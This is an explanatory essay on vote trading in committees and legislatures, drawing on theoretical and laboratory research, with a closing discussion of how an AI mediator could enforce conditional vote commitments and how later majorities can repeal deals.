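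A proof about vote trading shows that some series of trades always leads to a stable allocation of votes, for any number of voters and issues, as long as preferences are separable. If every beneficial trade has some chance of happening next, trading will eventually stop.

We can see why by giving each person a score, which is the number of ballots they hold on each issue times how much they care about it, added across the issues. A starts with one ballot on each issue and a score of 5 + 1 = 6. After swapping its Y ballot for B's X ballot, A has two ballots on X and a score of 10. There are only three ballots on each issue, so A's score can never exceed 18, and A can't keep making trades that raise it forever. Scores can fall in more complicated trades, but Casella and Palfrey show that there is always a sequence of trades in which they fall only a limited number of times.

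The deal between A and B is stable in this sense, even though a majority, A and C, would still prefer to pass only X. B now holds two of the three ballots on Y, so A and C can't defeat Y. The cycle of majorities reflects preferences counted at one vote each per issue, but stability depends on who holds the ballots after trading. Casella and Palfrey prove that with only two issues, trading always ends at either the outcome of separate votes or its exact opposite, whichever a majority prefers. Trading among the three blocs therefore ends with both X and Y passing.

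With at least three issues and five voters, trading can also end somewhere worse. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, five voters gain or lose these amounts if an issue passes:

| Issue | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Separate votes pass all three issues, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. But pairs of voters can still gain by trading:

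| After each step | Issues that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate votes | All | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade | Only 3 | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Voters 4 and 5 trade | All | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade | Only 1 | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

Trading stops there. Voters 2, 4 and 5 would all prefer to pass everything again, but voter 3 now holds three of the five ballots on issue 2 and won't give them up. Miller's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only deals that a majority prefers to separate votes, and here two of the five voters could change the result.

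Deals among larger groups can unravel even when nobody breaks a promise. Suppose four people each have a project that is worth 2 to its owner and −1 to each of the other three. Each project passes with the votes of its owner and three other voters who support all four, so each owner ends up with −1. The owners then trade votes to defeat all four projects, which brings them to 0. Two of them later trade their votes back and revive their own projects, which gives them 1 each and leaves the other two with −2. The other two do the same, and all four are at −1 again. A mediator could ask the four to agree that nobody may trade again without everyone's consent, but Casella and Palfrey leave open whether limits on re-trading would make stability more likely in general.

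### Looking further ahead

These traders are short-sighted, since they consider only what would happen if the vote took place immediately. Casella and Macé report that foresight can make things worse. They describe a version of the model in which people trade only if they prefer the final result, after everyone else's trades, to the result at the moment they trade. In some cases these people can't reach a stable allocation.

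Far-sighted voters keep a Condorcet winner only if they don't trade at all. If one exists, it is the outcome they start from, so the first voters to trade would gain nothing from a series of trades that ended there. Short-sighted voters can return to it by accident, as the five voters did after their second trade. Other definitions of foresight might give better results.

In their laboratory test, Casella and Palfrey had students trade votes by computer in committees of five. When trading closed, the allocation of votes was stable 76% of the time with two issues and 64% of the time in each of two versions with three issues. More than 80% of allocations were at most one trade away from stability.

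The students often reached stability in a different way from the one the theory describes. Only 17% to 26% of trades gave both traders an immediate gain. Trades that changed no result could still enlarge a majority and leave no pivotal votes to trade, so some of the stability was probably accidental. There was even less sign of foresight, since only about 4% to 6% of trades were between people who both ended the round better off than when they traded.

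The computer also cast everyone's votes for them, so the students had no chance to go back on a deal.

### The temptation to break a promise

Legislators usually can't hand over their ballots. They can only promise to vote a certain way, and the votes come one after another.

If X comes first, B keeps its side of the deal by voting for it and loses 1. A now has its gain of 5 and would lose 1 by voting for Y. If A breaks its promise, only X passes, and B ends up with −1. B can foresee this and may refuse to support X, so each bloc misses out on a gain of 4.

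Carrubba and Volden offered a solution in 2000. In their model, as Casella and Macé describe it, legislators vote on a series of proposals in every period, and anyone who breaks a deal loses support for their own proposals later. Cooperation can last if legislators care enough about the future.

The same reasoning shows how patient A has to be. Suppose X and Y come up in every round, A's favourite issue is worth *h*, and a gain in the next round is worth a fraction *d* of the same gain now. If A breaks its promise, it gets *h* once and nothing afterwards. If it keeps its promise, it gets *h* − 1 in every round, which is worth (*h* − 1)/(1 − *d*) in total. A therefore keeps its promise if

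(*h* − 1)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *h*, or *d* ≥ 1/*h*.

To keep the deal, A has to value the next round at only a fifth of the present one when *h* is 5, but at two-thirds when *h* is 1.5. The deal harms the group as a whole when *h* is between 1 and 2, so in this example the harmful deals are also the hardest to keep. A mediator who made every promise enforceable would remove this protection against harmful deals.

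*Legislative cooperation among impatient legislators* (2006) is more optimistic. In many of the settings it examines, cooperation can last even when legislators care little about the future, particularly when they bargain over many policy dimensions at once. But cooperation still depends on legislators meeting again, and one who is about to retire has less to fear from breaking a promise.

### Why earlier issues pass more often

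People sometimes return favours even when they will never knowingly meet again. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) tested this in *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform* with committees of three students, who voted on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the others, so it raised the group's total. The students couldn't talk or make agreements, and a computer randomly regrouped them for each of the 12 rounds. If everyone had cared only about their own points, every proposal would have failed.

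In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy compare these results with committees in which a chair chose the order of the proposals. The table shows how often people voted for a proposal that would cost them points:

| Voting method | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open ballots, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% |
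| Secret ballots, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Open ballots, chair sets the order | 75% | 51% | 28% |
| Secret ballots, chair sets the order | 45% | 32% | 20% |

Two people can support the first proposal in the hope that its winner will repay them when their own proposals come up. By the last proposal, nobody else has a proposal still to come, so they no longer have this reason to support it. Open ballots help because people can see whom to repay.

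Members did not reliably return votes, though. With open ballots and a random order, a member whose proposal came first returned a supporter's vote 39% of the time if the supporter's proposal came second, and 25% of the time if it came third. Voting for the first proposal still benefited the voter on average with open ballots, but not with secret ones.

Chairs soon learned to use the order to their advantage. They put their own proposal first in 61% of cases and last in only 8%. The other members did little to punish them for it.

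Some committees could also vote on all three proposals as a package before voting on them separately. The package gave everyone a net gain of 2 points, but any member could veto it. It failed 64% of the time when open ballots would follow and 48% of the time when the ballots would be secret. With open ballots, the member whose proposal was first in line vetoed the package 47% of the time overall, and the rate rose from about 20% in early rounds to about 70% in late ones. That member gained about 1.5 points more from a veto than from the package, while the member third in line lost almost 4 points when the package failed.

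Openness helped two people keep an unspoken deal, but it also encouraged them to abandon a better deal that included the third person. These experiments involved small stakes and symmetrical payoffs, and a real committee could discuss its plans. Even so, the results suggest that a mediator takes a risk by publishing votes without considering what the parties might do if the package fails.

### What an AI mediator could add

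A mediator could remove the advantage of going first by asking A and B to vote at the same time. But the temptation to cheat would remain, because whatever B does on X, A is still 1 better off if Y fails.

A conditional commitment works better. If the committee lets members vote through the system, A and B could each give the mediator a signed vote, with instructions to release both votes or neither. Neither bloc could then take the benefit and withhold its own vote. Software could also manage much longer chains of conditions than people can easily track, such as a deal in which six members each make their vote depend on the votes of two others.

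Most legislatures require members to cast their own votes, and referendums use secret ballots. The parties could instead add a clause to the law so that X takes effect only if Y also passes.

Records of promises can also help, especially when the same people will bargain again. A record could reduce honest misunderstandings by listing what each person agreed to, when the promise falls due and what would release them from it. If the group wants to preserve a package, it should also decide in advance what happens if someone vetoes it. If the proposals would then be taken in a random order, drawn only after the vote on the package, no one could veto the package knowing that their own proposal comes first.

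The parties may also want to attach payments or other benefits to the result. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, March 2025 version) explains why the rules for withdrawing such promises matter. Suppose two members of a committee would gain 2 each from a reform and a third would lose 3. The supporters have a majority, but the opponent could pay one of them 2.5 to switch sides. The opponent and the paid supporter would then both be better off than if the reform passed.

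The supporters can prevent this by promising the opponent 1 each if the reform passes. The payoffs are then 1, 1 and −1, and the opponent no longer gains by buying a vote. But either supporter could withdraw their promise and keep the money, since the two still have enough votes to pass the reform. Bribing the other supporter would then be worthwhile for the opponent again. Lazrak and Zhang prove that no set of promises is stable in this example if people can withdraw them freely. If withdrawing a promise requires the recipient's consent, stable sets of promises always exist, and any reform with a positive total gain passes.

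An AI mediator could enforce that rule by holding the money until after the vote. But the opponent would still be worse off than without the reform, so a stable deal isn't necessarily fair. The model also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain. It compares one reform with the status quo, but C could still propose a different package.

### What happens when the majority changes its mind

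No mediator can stop a later majority from repealing half of a deal. Once X and Y are both law, A and C would each gain 1 by repealing Y, and they can do so without B's vote. The UK Parliament can't bind its successors, so even a perfectly enforced vote trade there wouldn't protect B from a later bill repealing Y.

The Missouri Compromise of 1820 shows the danger of pairing a permanent concession with one that a legislature can repeal. The US Congress agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and banned slavery in most of the remaining northern part of the Louisiana Purchase. Congress repealed the ban in 1854, but Missouri remained a slave state.

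A mediator can point out this imbalance before anyone agrees, and look for issues to trade that are about equally easy to reverse. It could also suggest a clause under which X lapses if Parliament repeals Y. A would then lose 4 by joining C to repeal Y, instead of gaining 1. A later majority could still repeal the clause first, unless the constitution lets the parties protect it with a higher voting threshold. That threshold would also make it harder to undo a deal that most people came to regret.
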